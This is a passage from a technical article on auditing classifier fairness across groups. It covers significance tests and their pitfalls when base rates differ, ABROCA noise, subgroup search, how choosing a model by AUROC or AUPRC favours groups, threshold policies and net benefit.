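| Average precision (log-odds formula) | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.93) | 0.58 (0.36 to 0.77) |

Two groups' confidence intervals for average precision may not overlap even when the classifier separates positives from negatives equally well in both. The intervals account for sampling error but not for differences in base rate, so the auditor first has to choose a measure that is comparable across groups.

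An auditor can also calculate an interval for the gap itself. Choi and colleagues do this with another of Newcombe's methods, which combines the two groups' Wilson intervals. For recall in the samples above, the interval for the gap between A and B runs from 13 points in B's favour to 22 points in A's.

### Testing a gap by shuffling labels

A permutation test works for almost any measure. The auditor shuffles the group labels, recomputes the gap, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

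The plain permutation test is unreliable when base rates differ. For example, groups A and B may both have a true recall of 0.80, with 200 positives in A's sample of 1,000 and 20 in B's. After the group labels are shuffled, each group has about 110 positives. Recall varies much less with 110 positives than with 20, so the gaps after shuffling are typically smaller than the gaps chance produces between the real groups. By a normal approximation, the test would report a significant gap in about a quarter of such audits, although true recall is equal.

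DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in a milder case in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*. They simulated two groups of 200 people with base rates of 80% and 20%, and a classifier that correctly classified 90% of positives and 90% of negatives in both groups. At the 5% level, the test should have reported a gap in the share of missed positives in 5% of the 10,000 runs.

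| Method | Runs with a false finding |
|---|---|
| Plain permutation test | 12.2% |
| Basic bootstrap | 10.8% |
| Permutation test with a studentised statistic | 4.9% |

Studentising a gap means dividing it by its own standard error, in the real data and again in every shuffle. This puts the gaps on a common scale, however many positives they are based on. FairTest, an open-source audit package, used an unstudentised test of the correlation between a protected attribute and a model's errors. In a simulation with no such correlation, the test reported a correlation in 75% of runs.

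Another remedy is to shuffle group labels separately among the positives and among the negatives, which keeps 200 positives in one group and 20 in the other. This is simple and works well for recall and FPR. DiCiccio and colleagues note that it assumes positives look alike in the two groups, as do negatives, which is a stronger assumption than equal performance. Groups with equal AUROCs but shifted scores would violate it, so comparing AUROCs still requires the studentised version.

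### Many groups, many tests

If an audit tests 20 groups and finds one gap with a p-value of 0.04, that gap is weak evidence of a real difference. Even if the classifier performed equally well on every group, there would be a 64% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05, assuming the tests were independent.

When an audit runs many tests, the Holm–Bonferroni correction ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten tests, the smallest has to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of even one false finding at 5% or less. Looser corrections, such as Benjamini–Hochberg, limit the expected share of false findings among those reported.

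Correcting for multiple tests reduces statistical power, the chance that a test detects a gap that really exists. With ten tests, a gap has to be 2.8 standard errors wide to pass the first step of the correction, instead of the usual 1.96. Running fewer tests therefore preserves power. With ten groups, an auditor who tests each group against the people outside it runs ten tests instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair.

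Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox takes that approach but defines "outside" oddly. It compares women under 25 with people who are neither women nor under 25. This leaves out young men and older women, so the test can't show whether a gap comes from sex, age or the combination. The toolbox does protect against another mistake, which is picking the group with the worst figure and testing only that one. The correction for multiple tests must count every group the auditor looked at.

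### ABROCA is never zero in a sample

ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves, needs special care because chance can only increase it when the true curves are identical. The sampled curves still differ and cross, and every gap between them adds to the area, whichever curve is higher.

Borchers and Baker simulated two groups with the same true AUROC of 0.8 and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. With 100 cases, 97.5% of the values were above about 0.03, so an auditor who treated values in the usual range as evidence of a difference would nearly always find one that did not exist. The problem was worse when one group was much smaller than the other or one outcome was much rarer, and worst when both were true. The worst dropout model in one of Gardner and colleagues' courses had an ABROCA of 0.043, which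 would be ordinary for a fair model tested on 500 students.

No standard formula describes how large ABROCA gets by chance. Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, compared simulated ABROCA values with the normal, t, F and Weibull distributions. The Weibull came closest but was inaccurate in the tails, which a significance test relies on. He therefore recommends a randomisation test, which shuffles the group labels as above and compares the observed ABROCA with the values from the shuffled data.

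The test needs a lot of data. With 1,000 test cases split evenly between two groups, it reached 80% power only when the true AUROCs differed by 0.1 or more. For a difference of 0.05, even 2,000 cases were too few. When Borchers assigned 90% of the cases to one group or one outcome, power stayed low even with 2,000 cases and a difference of 0.1. Test sets in educational research rarely exceed 2,000 cases, so many published findings of fairness in that field may be inconclusive.

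His test shuffles group labels without regard to outcome, and he varied outcome imbalance but did not study groups with different base rates. The false alarms that DiCiccio and colleagues found could therefore occur here too, and shuffling within each outcome would be a sensible precaution. His simulated groups differed in AUROC, but he did not design their ROC curves to cross, so ABROCA's power to detect crossed curves remains unknown. Detecting them is the main reason to prefer ABROCA to a simple difference in AUROC.

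### Searching for groups nobody named

The worst-served people may belong to a group that nobody thought to list, such as married women in a particular job. Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, built a tool that searches for such groups automatically. It describes each subgroup by a combination of attributes and scores it by how far its AUROC falls below that of the whole dataset. AUPRC can take the place of AUROC. Two optional factors then adjust the score:

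score = (size of subgroup)^α × (class balance)^β × (overall AUROC − subgroup AUROC)

Class balance is the number of people in the rarer class divided by the number in the more common one. It is 1 when the classes are equal and close to 0 when one is very rare.

Without these factors, the search mostly finds differences due to chance. In a dataset of about 200,000 census records, the five worst subgroups by AUROC had 25 people on average, and only one of the five passed a significance test. With both α and β set to 1, the average size rose to 6,753, and 99 of the 100 subgroups the search returned were significant.

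The tool tests significance on data not used in the search. For each subgroup, it draws 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance, and the p-value is the share of subsets on which the classifier performs at least as badly. It then applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the share of false findings and remains valid when subgroups overlap. In small datasets, almost no subgroups remained significant. In one with 690 credit applications, the search by AUROC returned 41 subgroups, none of them significant.

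Siegl and colleagues also tested the tool on a fault they had planted. They reversed the scores of 54 people who shared a combination of attributes, which cut that subgroup's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.10. The unadjusted search missed the subgroup, while the adjusted search by AUROC ranked it first. Searches by AUPRC missed it even with the adjustments, partly because AUPRC varies with the share of positives.

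However, the class-balance factor is a poor fit for rare outcomes. Class balance is 0.25 in group A and 0.02 in group B. With β set to 1 and groups of equal size, B's AUROC would have to fall 12 times as far short as A's to get the same score. The factor guards against noise, but estimates are noisy when there are few positives, and a large group with a low base rate can have plenty. An auditor working with rare positives could set β to 0 and require a minimum number of positives instead.

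The comparison with random subsets has a subtler flaw, which is that random subsets mix people from different groups, so part of their AUROC comes from telling the groups apart. In the running example, the calibrated score has an AUROC of 0.973 on the pooled data and 0.961 within each group. With enough data, the tool would report both A and B as significantly worse than average.

The choice of test can matter as much as the choice of score. In simulations for *FairTree* (2026), another method that searches for badly served subgroups, a permutation test had little power to detect real differences in samples of 500 people, whether the smaller group had 50 members or 250. A fluctuation test, which checks whether errors change as people are sorted by an attribute, had much more power, even when the smaller group was 20% of the sample.

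### A significant gap in the wrong measure

A statistically significant gap between groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but it can easily come entirely from different base rates. At the threshold of 1.64, accuracy is 0.92 in group A and 0.95 in group B only because negatives are easier to classify correctly and B has more of them. With 10,000 people in each group, that gap is nearly eight standard errors.

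Sutariya and Petersen trained a neural network to recognise malignant skin lesions in ISIC2020, a public image collection, and tested it on a fifth of the data. Accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, but the differences mostly followed the subgroups' base rates, and no difference in AUROC was significant. An auditor who tested only accuracy would have reported that the model served several groups badly.

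The test found no significant AUROC gap between subgroups, but the model could still have ranked lesions noticeably worse in some of them. Only about 2% of the images in ISIC2020 show malignant lesions, so a fifth of the collection has little more than a hundred malignant images, divided among all the subgroups. The network was also very poorly calibrated overall, which AUROC doesn't measure.

### When the test finds nothing

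Suppose the classifier's true recall is 0.80 in group A and 0.70 in group B, and an auditor tests 1,000 people from each. If 20 of the people from B are positives, the audit has about a 15% chance of finding a significant difference, even though the classifier misses 30% of B's positives and 20% of A's. B's recall would have to fall to about 0.5 for the test to have 80% power.

In very small groups, no result could be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) shows how extreme a group's outcomes must be, at each group size, before a test can detect unequal treatment. For example, if a lender rejects 75% of all applicants, ten applicants from one group would all be rejected by chance 5.6% of the time, so even ten rejections out of ten would not be significant at the 5% level.

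Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, looked for this effect in simulated patients with 16 diseases. For each attribute, such as age or income, they measured the largest gap in recall or FPR between categories. They also used the number of positives in the attribute's smallest category to estimate the minimum detectable effect, the smallest gap that the test would find 80% of the time.

| Attribute | Average gap | Positives in smallest category | Minimum detectable effect | Diseases with a significant gap |
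|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.274 | 9 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.185 | 123 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.113 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 0.095 | 112 | 0.17 | 16 of 16 |
| Sex | 0.034 | 149 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |

The race gap was larger than the food security gap but was significant less often, because it was based on so few positives. The results for age and sex look identical in the last column, but the sex gap was small and the researchers had built in no disparity. The age gap would have had to be three times as large for the test to detect it reliably, so the result can't show that the model treats age groups alike. The researchers' formula for the smallest detectable gap is a useful warning about scale, but it is only approximate, since the disability gap was well below the minimum it gave and was still significant for every disease.

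*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes to measure unfairness by the part of a gap that chance can't explain. A gap of 0.15 with an interval from 0.05 to 0.25 counts as 0.05, and a gap whose interval includes zero counts as zero. This keeps developers from responding to noise when they train a model. In an audit, however, averaging these scores would treat a group that is too small to judge as if it had no gap. Roy and colleagues report the minimum detectable effect beside every gap, which helps a reader tell such a group from one that is served well.

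Choi and colleagues recommend confidence intervals over p-values because a wide interval shows the lack of evidence. They suggest the bootstrap for small groups, although simulations by Boyd, Eng and Page give reason to distrust it for AUPRC when there are few positives.

To support a claim of equal treatment, an auditor can decide in advance how large a gap would be tolerable and check whether the whole interval lies within that limit. If the limit is 5 points of recall in either direction, the interval for A and B, which runs from 13 points in one direction to 22 in the other, is too wide to show whether the gap is tolerable. Even if the measured gap were zero, each group would need about 490 positives for the interval to fit within the limit. For B, that means a random sample of about 24,500 people, or far fewer if the auditor can collect extra positives from the same source.

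## How the choice of measure favours one group in model selection

Developers usually train dozens of versions of a classifier before anyone audits it. The versions differ in settings such as the number of decision trees or the weight given to each group's data. Developers compare them on a validation set, which is data kept back for this purpose, and usually keep the one with the best single score for the whole population. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025), for example, describes choosing a classifier by its validation AUPRC, for the usual reason that positives are often rare. Mottez and colleagues also used AUPRC to judge the overall performance of their chest X-ray models.

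If one version of a classifier works better for group A and another for group B, the single measure used to choose between them determines which group benefits. An auditor who sees only the selected version can't tell that there was a choice.

### What an improvement is worth in each group

Average precision gives more credit for corrections near the top of the ranking, so it matters which group's members are there. If the developers in the running example rank people by probabilities calibrated separately for each group, about 1,085 people score at least as high as the median positive in A. Only 33 of them are from B, although B makes up half the population and has 9% of the positives. B's median positive is at about rank 2,400.

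Swapping a negative with the positive ranked just below it raises pooled average precision 2.8 times as much at group A's median positive as at group B's, according to the formula for the effect of such a swap. Pooled AUROC rises by the same amount in both cases.

A new version of a model changes many scores at once, so single swaps aren't enough to show which group a measure favours. Suppose instead that a new version raises the raw score of every positive in one group by the same small amount and changes nothing else. For each measure, the table gives the rise when that group is A divided by the rise when it is B.

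| People ranked by | Pooled AUROC | Pooled average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 10 | 10 |
| Probability calibrated by group | 3.2 | 6.3 |

Both measures favour A in both rows, mainly because A has ten times as many positives. With the raw score, positives from the two groups are at the same ranks, so only their number matters. Calibration moves B's positives down the list, where there are more negatives to overtake. AUROC counts all overtaken negatives equally, but average precision counts those further down the list less. Choosing by average precision instead of AUROC therefore doubles A's advantage when scores are calibrated by group, but does not change it with the raw score.

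### The theorem

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) formalized this tendency as a theorem in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. The formula that expresses AUPRC as a weighted average of the FPR and the literature review on how the advice to use AUPRC spread also come from this paper.

The theorem concerns two groups and a classifier that is perfectly calibrated in the group with the lower base rate. As that base rate approaches zero, the single correction that would raise AUPRC most involves two members of the group with the higher base rate, with probability approaching one.

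The proof first shows that the most valuable correction is the highest one in the ranking. It then shows that few people can have high calibrated scores in a group where positives are rare. If the base rate is b, at most a share b/t of the group can score above t. With a base rate of 2%, no more than 4% of the group can score above 0.5 (in group B, about 1% do). As b tends to zero, the group disappears from the top of the ranking, while the other group still has mistakes there.

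The first step isn't true of every ranking, as the earlier counterexamples showed. The theorem doesn't need it, for a reason that also shows how little the limit proves. The sample size is fixed, so a group whose base rate tends to zero ends up with no positives. A mistake within the group requires one of its positives to be ranked below one of its negatives, so the group has no internal mistakes left to correct. Calibration also pushes the scores of its negatives towards zero, so they no longer outrank the other group's positives. Every remaining mistake is within the other group, so any measure would put the best correction there, including AUROC and even a measure that gave most credit to corrections at the bottom of the list.

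The theorem therefore doesn't show that AUPRC is worse than AUROC for a group with few positives. The relevant comparison is between groups that both have positives, as in the table above, where A's advantage is finite and AUPRC makes it larger.

McDermott and colleagues call perfect calibration the theorem's most restrictive assumption. The raw score in the running example isn't calibrated in B, and average precision then treats a positive in B the same as one in A.

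### Simulated selection

McDermott and colleagues next simulated a developer who improves a classifier step by step, guided by one measure. One group had a base rate of 5% and the other 1%. The AUROC was about 0.85 within each group and overall. They ran each procedure on 20 randomly generated datasets.

In the first procedure, each group had 200 people, and the simulated developer corrected one mistake at a time for 50 steps. Nearly all the benefit went to the group with the higher base rate under AUPRC, while the groups improved about equally under AUROC. This result follows almost directly from the set-up. For AUPRC, the program always corrected the highest-ranked mistake, without calculating AUPRC to choose it. For AUROC, under which all corrections are worth the same, it picked a mistake at random.

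The second procedure was more realistic, because a change could also make the ranking worse. Each group had 100 people. At each of 25 steps, the program generated 15 random reshufflings of the ranking (20, according to the paper's appendix) and kept the one with the best value of the chosen measure. Nobody moved more than three places in any reshuffling. Selecting by AUROC improved both groups. Selecting by AUPRC improved the group with the higher base rate and lowered the other group's AUROC.

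That decline is the paper's strongest evidence that choosing by AUPRC can do active harm. But with 1% positives among 100 people, the lower-prevalence group had only one, so its AUROC was the share of the 99 negatives who ranked below that person. A positive well down the list has little effect on AUPRC, so random reshuffling could easily move that person down without lowering AUPRC much. Averaging over 20 datasets makes a fluke less likely, but it can't show how large the effect would be in a validation set with hundreds of positives in each group.

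### Four real datasets

McDermott and colleagues also trained real models on four datasets that fairness researchers often use. The models predicted income above $50,000 (adult), reoffending within two years (compas), passing the bar exam (lsac) and death in intensive care (mimic). They compared groups by sex and by race in each dataset, after randomly discarding people until the two groups were the same size.

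| Dataset | Groups | Higher base rate | Lower base rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | Sex | 30.1% | 10.7% | 2.8 |
| adult | Race | 24.6% | 12.2% | 2.0 |
| mimic | Race | 13.9% | 9.3% | 1.5 |
| compas | Sex | 52.0% | 39.4% | 1.3 |
| compas | Race | 55.4% | 42.3% | 1.3 |
| lsac | Race | 96.5% | 77.2% | 1.3 |
| mimic | Sex | 12.5% | 11.9% | 1.1 |
| lsac | Sex | 96.0% | 95.0% | 1.0 |

The models were XGBoost classifiers, which combine many small decision trees. For each of ten ways of weighting the groups in training, the researchers tried 50 random combinations of settings, and they repeated this on 20 random splits of the data. They then measured the correlation between the models' overall validation scores, in AUROC or AUPRC, and their test-set gaps between groups. The gap is the AUROC of the group with the higher base rate minus that of the other group. If AUPRC favours the group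 with the higher base rate, the correlation should be stronger for AUPRC than for AUROC.

Results were mixed where the base rates were close. Where they were further apart, overall AUPRC tracked the gap more closely than overall AUROC did. Across the eight rows of the table, the difference between the two measures' correlations with the gap grew with the difference in base rates (Spearman's rank correlation 0.905, p = 0.002). Neural networks gave similar results.

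The p-value overstates the evidence because the eight points aren't independent. They come from four datasets, and the sex and race rows from the same dataset share many people. Training weights ranged from 1 to 50 and applied only to the group with the higher base rate, so no model gave extra weight to the other group.

A more basic limitation is that a difference between two correlations doesn't measure how much the lower group would lose if a developer chose a model by AUPRC. Measuring that requires comparing the group's AUROC in the model chosen by AUPRC with its AUROC in the model chosen by AUROC. Both criteria might well lead to the same model, or to two that serve the group almost equally well.

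The experiments support the direction of the effect but not its size. The largest ratio of base rates in the real data was 2.8, compared with 5 in the simulations and 10 in the running example. The effect may be much stronger at those higher ratios, but no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on data with larger differences in base rates.

### Is AUROC the fairer choice?

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing models when nobody knows how the models will be used, when missing a positive has serious consequences, or when scarce resources have to benefit all groups equally. They reserve AUPRC for cases where false positives are expensive and fairness between groups isn't an issue, such as choosing molecules for laboratory tests. They add that developers can still report both measures.

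Their advice to use AUROC when resources are scarce doesn't quite fit their reasoning. They say a suitable measure would prioritise high-scoring mistakes within each group, so that the people at highest risk in every group get help. AUROC doesn't do that, because it gives as much credit for correcting mistakes among people who have no chance of being selected as for correcting high-scoring ones. A partial AUROC computed separately for each group comes much closer.

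Selecting a model by AUROC over the whole population can also leave a group with few positives worse off. Suppose the developers in the running example are considering a new version that separates positives from negatives better in A but worse in B. The table gives results at the raw threshold of 1.64, where the FPR is 0.05 in both groups.

| | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUROC | 0.961 | 0.967 |
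| AUROC in A | 0.961 | 0.971 |
| AUROC in B | 0.961 | 0.920 |
| Recall in A | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Recall in B | 0.80 | 0.64 |

A developer who goes by pooled AUROC or pooled average precision would choose the new version. It finds about 100 more positives in A and 33 fewer in B, with the same number of false alarms. Someone who wants to find as many sick people as possible could defend that choice, but it does not benefit both groups equally, and AUROC does not show this.

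Several studies from 2026 found that the model with the best AUROC didn't have the smallest gaps between groups. *FairSelect* (2026) compared models that predict strokes in people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). Their AUROCs ranged from 0.653 to 0.826. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, had the highest, but a random forest had the best fairness results. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark of models that read images of the retina, found that models with a higher AUROC tended to have wider gaps in recall and FPR. Models trained only on images had the highest average AUROC and the widest gap between age groups, while general-purpose language models that also accept images had the narrowest gap.

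Random scores would have no gaps at all, so smaller gaps alone are not a reason for a developer to prefer the weaker models. The models with a higher AUROC in *FOCUS* were also better calibrated on average, so differences in base rates between age groups may explain some of the widening gap.

Selecting a model by each group's own AUROC would not remove gaps that arise at a shared threshold. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) traced group differences to the use of a shared threshold across 133 disease classifiers, and *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) found the same pattern in models for patients treated for opioid addiction.

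### Choosing by the worst-off group

An alternative is to compute the measure for each group and choose the model whose lowest group score is highest. In the example above, this rule keeps the current version, because the lowest group AUROC would fall from 0.961 to 0.920.

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared three ways of choosing among the same models on ten medical image datasets. The first chose the model with the highest overall AUROC. The second chose the model with the highest worst-group AUROC, considering only models that no other model beat for one group without doing worse for another. The third chose the model closest to an ideal point, made up of the best AUROC any model achieved for each group.

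Choosing models by their worst-group performance gave a significantly better worst-group AUROC than choosing by overall AUROC, with an average rank of about 1.5 out of 3 against about 2.5. It did not significantly lower overall AUROC, though a rank test on a limited number of datasets could easily miss a small loss. None of the ten special training methods that Zong and colleagues tried was significantly better than ordinary training. Changing the selection rule therefore looks like an easy improvement, since it needs no new models.

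*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) also found, using images of faces, that selecting models for smaller gaps between groups without much loss of accuracy gave smaller gaps on several datasets than selecting them by overall performance. It showed this for three training methods picked because the differences were easiest to see, so the typical benefit is probably smaller.

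The main problem with the worst-group rule is noise, which is greater when positives are rare. Suppose 50 versions of a model all truly find 80% of B's positives, and the validation set contains 20 of those positives. If the versions' errors were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one version would find 95% or more of those 20. The developer would choose that version even though it was no better for B than the others. In practice the versions make many of the same errors, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

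Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026) simulated the trade-off in *ShakyPrepend*, using prediction error rather than AUROC. They designed the data so that the settings with the lowest overall error did not have the lowest worst-group error. With 26,000 training points, choosing settings by worst-group error reduced the worst group's error. With 260, it was unreliable, and for one method it gave the worst group a higher error than choosing by overall error did. They advise developers with little validation data to choose settings by overall error.

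Having many groups causes similar trouble. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found that with eight groups, choosing models by plain accuracy gave slightly better worst-group accuracy than choosing them by worst-group accuracy itself. With four or more groups, choosing by the average accuracy of the three worst groups worked better. This is a reasonable compromise when the groups are of similar size, but if one group is much smaller than the others, its accuracy estimate may still be the noisiest of the three.

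Recall alone is a bad measure for choosing models by their worst-group score, because a classifier that flags everyone has a recall of 1 in every group. *M²FGB* (2025) chose models by a weighted mix of accuracy and worst-group recall. On three of its four datasets, the selected models flagged everyone once recall had more than half the weight. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* likewise argues that training has to raise the overall AUROC as well as maximise the smallest group AUROC.

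Average precision depends on the base rate, so B would count as the worst-off group even if the classifier served it somewhat better than A. Mottez and colleagues aimed for high overall AUPRC and a small gap in AUPRC between groups. With base rates like A's and B's, the first aim favours improvements in A, and under the second, a model would count as fairer if it served A worse.

The ideal-point rule avoids this flaw because it compares each version's result for B with the best result any version achieved for B. Both results come from the same people, so the base rate is the same and average precision is a fair measure for the comparison. In the running example, a version with an average precision of 0.58 in B would have no shortfall in B if no other version scored higher.

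### Choosing by results at the planned threshold

If the developers know how they will use the classifier, they can compare versions at the operating point they expect to use instead of by the area under a curve. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026), a study of errors in training labels, excluded AUROC because it averages over false positive rates that may not match actual use. It reported average precision and the recall at false positive rate limits fixed in advance. The usual limits were 5% and 10%, with 1% and 2% added for a dataset from a gamma-ray telescope, where false positives are worse than missed signals.

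The same approach works with groups. In the running example, a hospital that can tolerate an FPR of 5% might choose the version with the highest recall in the worse-served group at that limit. That would be the current version, with a recall of 0.80 against 0.64. If the hospital could examine only 2,650 people, it would be better to flag the 2,650 highest-scoring people under each version and compare recall and precision in each group. Equal FPRs would no longer be guaranteed, so this comparison would also show whether a version had shifted one group's scores relative to the other's.

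Metrics measured at a single threshold depend on fewer people than an AUROC does, so they are noisier, and they are a poor guide to how a version would perform at a different threshold. A developer who isn't sure of the threshold can check whether the same version wins at several plausible ones. Whatever rule the developer uses to choose a version, the winner's validation results will tend to be too good, because it won partly by luck. The audit therefore needs test data that wasn't used to make the choice.

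## Setting thresholds and reporting an audit

A selected model only produces scores, so somebody has to decide which scores lead to action. That decision can change how the model treats each group more than any further training would.

### Three threshold policies

This example compares three policies for groups A and B. The raw cut-off flags everyone with a raw score above 1.64. The probability cut-off flags everyone whose group-calibrated probability is at least 0.5. The equal-precision policy gives each group its own cut-off so that 80% of flags in each group are correct.

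Only the equal-precision policy needs a new calculation. At a precision of 0.80, the odds that a flag is correct are 4, and these odds equal the base-rate odds times recall/FPR. In A, the base-rate odds are 0.25, so recall/FPR has to be 16, which the raw threshold of 1.64 already achieves. In B, the base-rate odds are 0.0204, so recall/FPR has to be about 196, which requires a raw threshold of about 2.94. At that threshold, recall in B is 0.33. The classifier flags 81 people in B, 65 of them correctly, and misses 135 of the 200 positives.

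The table gives the results per 1,000 members of each group. A has 200 positives per 1,000 people and B has 20.

| Policy | Missed in A | False alarms in A | Missed in B | False alarms in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cut-off of 1.64 | 40 | 40 | 4 | 49 |
| Probability cut-off of 0.5 | 49 | 29 | 12.5 | 2.4 |
| Precision of 0.80 in each group | 40 | 40 | 13.5 | 1.6 |

If a flag leads to something helpful, such as treatment, B's positives do best under the raw cut-off, which misses 4 in every 20. The other two policies miss well over half. If a flag leads to something harmful, such as a police search, B's negatives do much better under those two policies, because false alarms fall from 49 per 1,000 people to about 2. The choice matters less for group A. Compared with the other two policies, which treat A identically, the probability cut-off produces 11 fewer false alarms per 1,000 people and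 misses 9 more positives.

Equal precision requires stronger evidence to flag someone in B than in A. A person at the cut-off has a 40% chance of being positive in A and a 58% chance in B, so someone in B with a 50% chance of being ill would go untreated while someone in A with a 45% chance would be treated. The raw cut-off errs in the opposite direction, since it flags people in B whose chance is only 5%.

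Separate cut-offs may also be unlawful. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests, or adjusting the scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In hiring, this rules out the equal-precision policy for such groups. It probably also rules out calibrating probabilities separately by race or sex, because that adjusts the scores. The law differs between countries and between fields such as hiring, lending and medicine, so a developer needs legal advice before using group membership in a decision. An auditor can still calculate the effects of each policy to show what each group loses under a single cut-off.

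### How much depends on the threshold in practice

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, the largest test of this question so far, compared racial groups within each of two US hospitals, using 117 chest X-ray classifiers. Each classifier had one threshold for all patients, set to find 80% of the positives in validation data.

None of the 117 classifiers had a significant racial difference in AUROC at either hospital, but at one hospital 107 had a significant racial difference in FPR. In the median classifier there, the worst-off group had 12 more false alarms per 100 images without the condition than the best-off group. At the other hospital, 54 classifiers had a significant difference in FPR, and the median gap was 6 false alarms per 100 such images.

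The groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed findings. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the classifiers typically raised false alarms on 13% of clear images from Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% of those from White patients. They detected the condition in 50% of affected images from Hispanic or Latino patients and 70% of those from White patients. We would expect this pattern if one threshold put the groups at different points on similar ROC curves.

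Changing the training data did not narrow the racial gap in FPR. The median gap was 0.096 for models whose image-processing part had trained on racially balanced data, and 0.093 for a model whose image-processing part was untrained, with random weights. The researchers therefore suggest examining the threshold before retraining a model, which seems sensible. They did not test any threshold method, though, and their AUROC comparison could easily miss a moderate difference. At the first hospital, a typical AUROC gap had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant even before correction for multiple tests, and the median observed gap was 0.06.

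They also mention a remedy that doesn't use race. In an earlier study, Lotter set a separate threshold for each direction from which a chest X-ray can be taken, which reduced a racial gap in missed diagnoses. If the two groups tend to be X-rayed from different directions, this can remove part of the gap while applying the same threshold to patients whose X-rays were taken from the same direction.

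### Net benefit

None of this shows which policy is best, because that depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Net benefit is a measure that includes this comparison.

Suppose a doctor would treat a patient whose chance of being ill is 10% or more, and would not treat anyone below that. At exactly 10%, treating and not treating must be equally good. One chance in ten of helping then balances nine chances in ten of treating needlessly, so the doctor must think that helping one ill patient is worth nine needless treatments. In general, a cut-off of t implies that a false alarm does t/(1 − t) times as much harm as a correct flag does good. For a population of n people:

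net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

A model is worth using only if it has a higher net benefit than flagging everybody and a higher net benefit than flagging nobody, which is zero.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate net benefit with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They tested it on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. Doctors often use a cut-off of 10% to decide on more extensive surgery. At that cut-off, ADNEX flagged 414 of the women with cancer and 164 of those without. Its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9, or 0.44. Giving all 894 women extensive surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.43.

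The gain from the model is small, about 0.014, which is equivalent to finding 14 more cancers per 1,000 women with no additional needless operations. The gain is small even though ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, because half of the women had cancer and, at a cut-off of 10%, a needless operation counts for so little that operating on everybody is already a good policy.

The next table shows net benefit for groups A and B, measured as correct flags minus weighted false alarms per 1,000 people. In the first pair of columns, a false alarm is assumed to do as much harm as a correct flag does good (t = 0.5), and in the second pair, a ninth as much (t = 0.1). The last row shows a policy that flags everyone with a calibrated probability of at least 0.1.

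| Policy | A, t = 0.5 | B, t = 0.5 | A, t = 0.1 | B, t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cut-off of 1.64 | 120 | −33 | 156 | 10.6 |
| Probability cut-off of 0.5 | 122 | 5.1 | 148 | 7.2 |
| Precision of 0.80 in each group | 120 | 4.9 | 156 | 6.3 |
| Probability cut-off of 0.1 | 45 | −12 | 172 | 11.3 |

The raw cut-off is worse for B than having no classifier when the two kinds of error matter equally, but it is nearly the best policy for B when a missed case matters much more than a false alarm. In each column, the best policy is the probability cut-off that matches the assumed harms. This follows mathematically if the probabilities are calibrated in each group. Equal precision is never the best policy, because precision is an average over everyone flagged, while the best cut-off depends on the people close to it.

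Net benefit can't show whether a classifier works equally well in two groups. Its highest possible value is the base rate, so A can reach 200 per 1,000 people and B only 20. Some researchers divide by the base rate so that the maximum is 1, but at t = 0.1 the best policy then scores 0.86 in A and 0.57 in B, even though the two groups have identical ROC curves. An auditor should use net benefit to compare policies within a group, and to check that in every group the classifier beats both flagging everybody and flagging nobody.

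The choice of t is also a judgement about people's interests. For Van Calster and colleagues' case study, clinicians from several countries suggested reasonable cut-offs ranging from 5% to 40%. According to the guidance, the right weights can vary with the patient, the clinician and the health system. Using the same t for A and B assumes that errors are equally harmful in both groups. If people in B have less access to a second opinion, for example, a missed case may harm them more.

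### What the guidance says about AUROC and AUPRC

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures for medical models that estimate probabilities. They consider four things essential to report:

- AUROC;
- a calibration chart;
- a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit over a range of reasonable cut-offs;
- a chart of the predicted probabilities of people with and without the condition.

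*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, makes the same recommendations.

In their guidance, Van Calster and colleagues reject the claim that AUROC is misleading when positives are rare. They argue that AUROC measures ranking and should not be expected to reflect the costs of errors as well. For the same reason, even a very high AUROC does not show that a model is useful.

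They advise against AUPRC for medical decisions because it depends on the base rate, ignores true negatives and has no clear interpretation. The dependence on the base rate is the strongest objection, and it makes AUPRC unsuitable for comparing A with B. The objection about interpretation is overstated, since average precision is the mean of the precision values at the rank of each positive. They also reject F1, which shares most of these faults.

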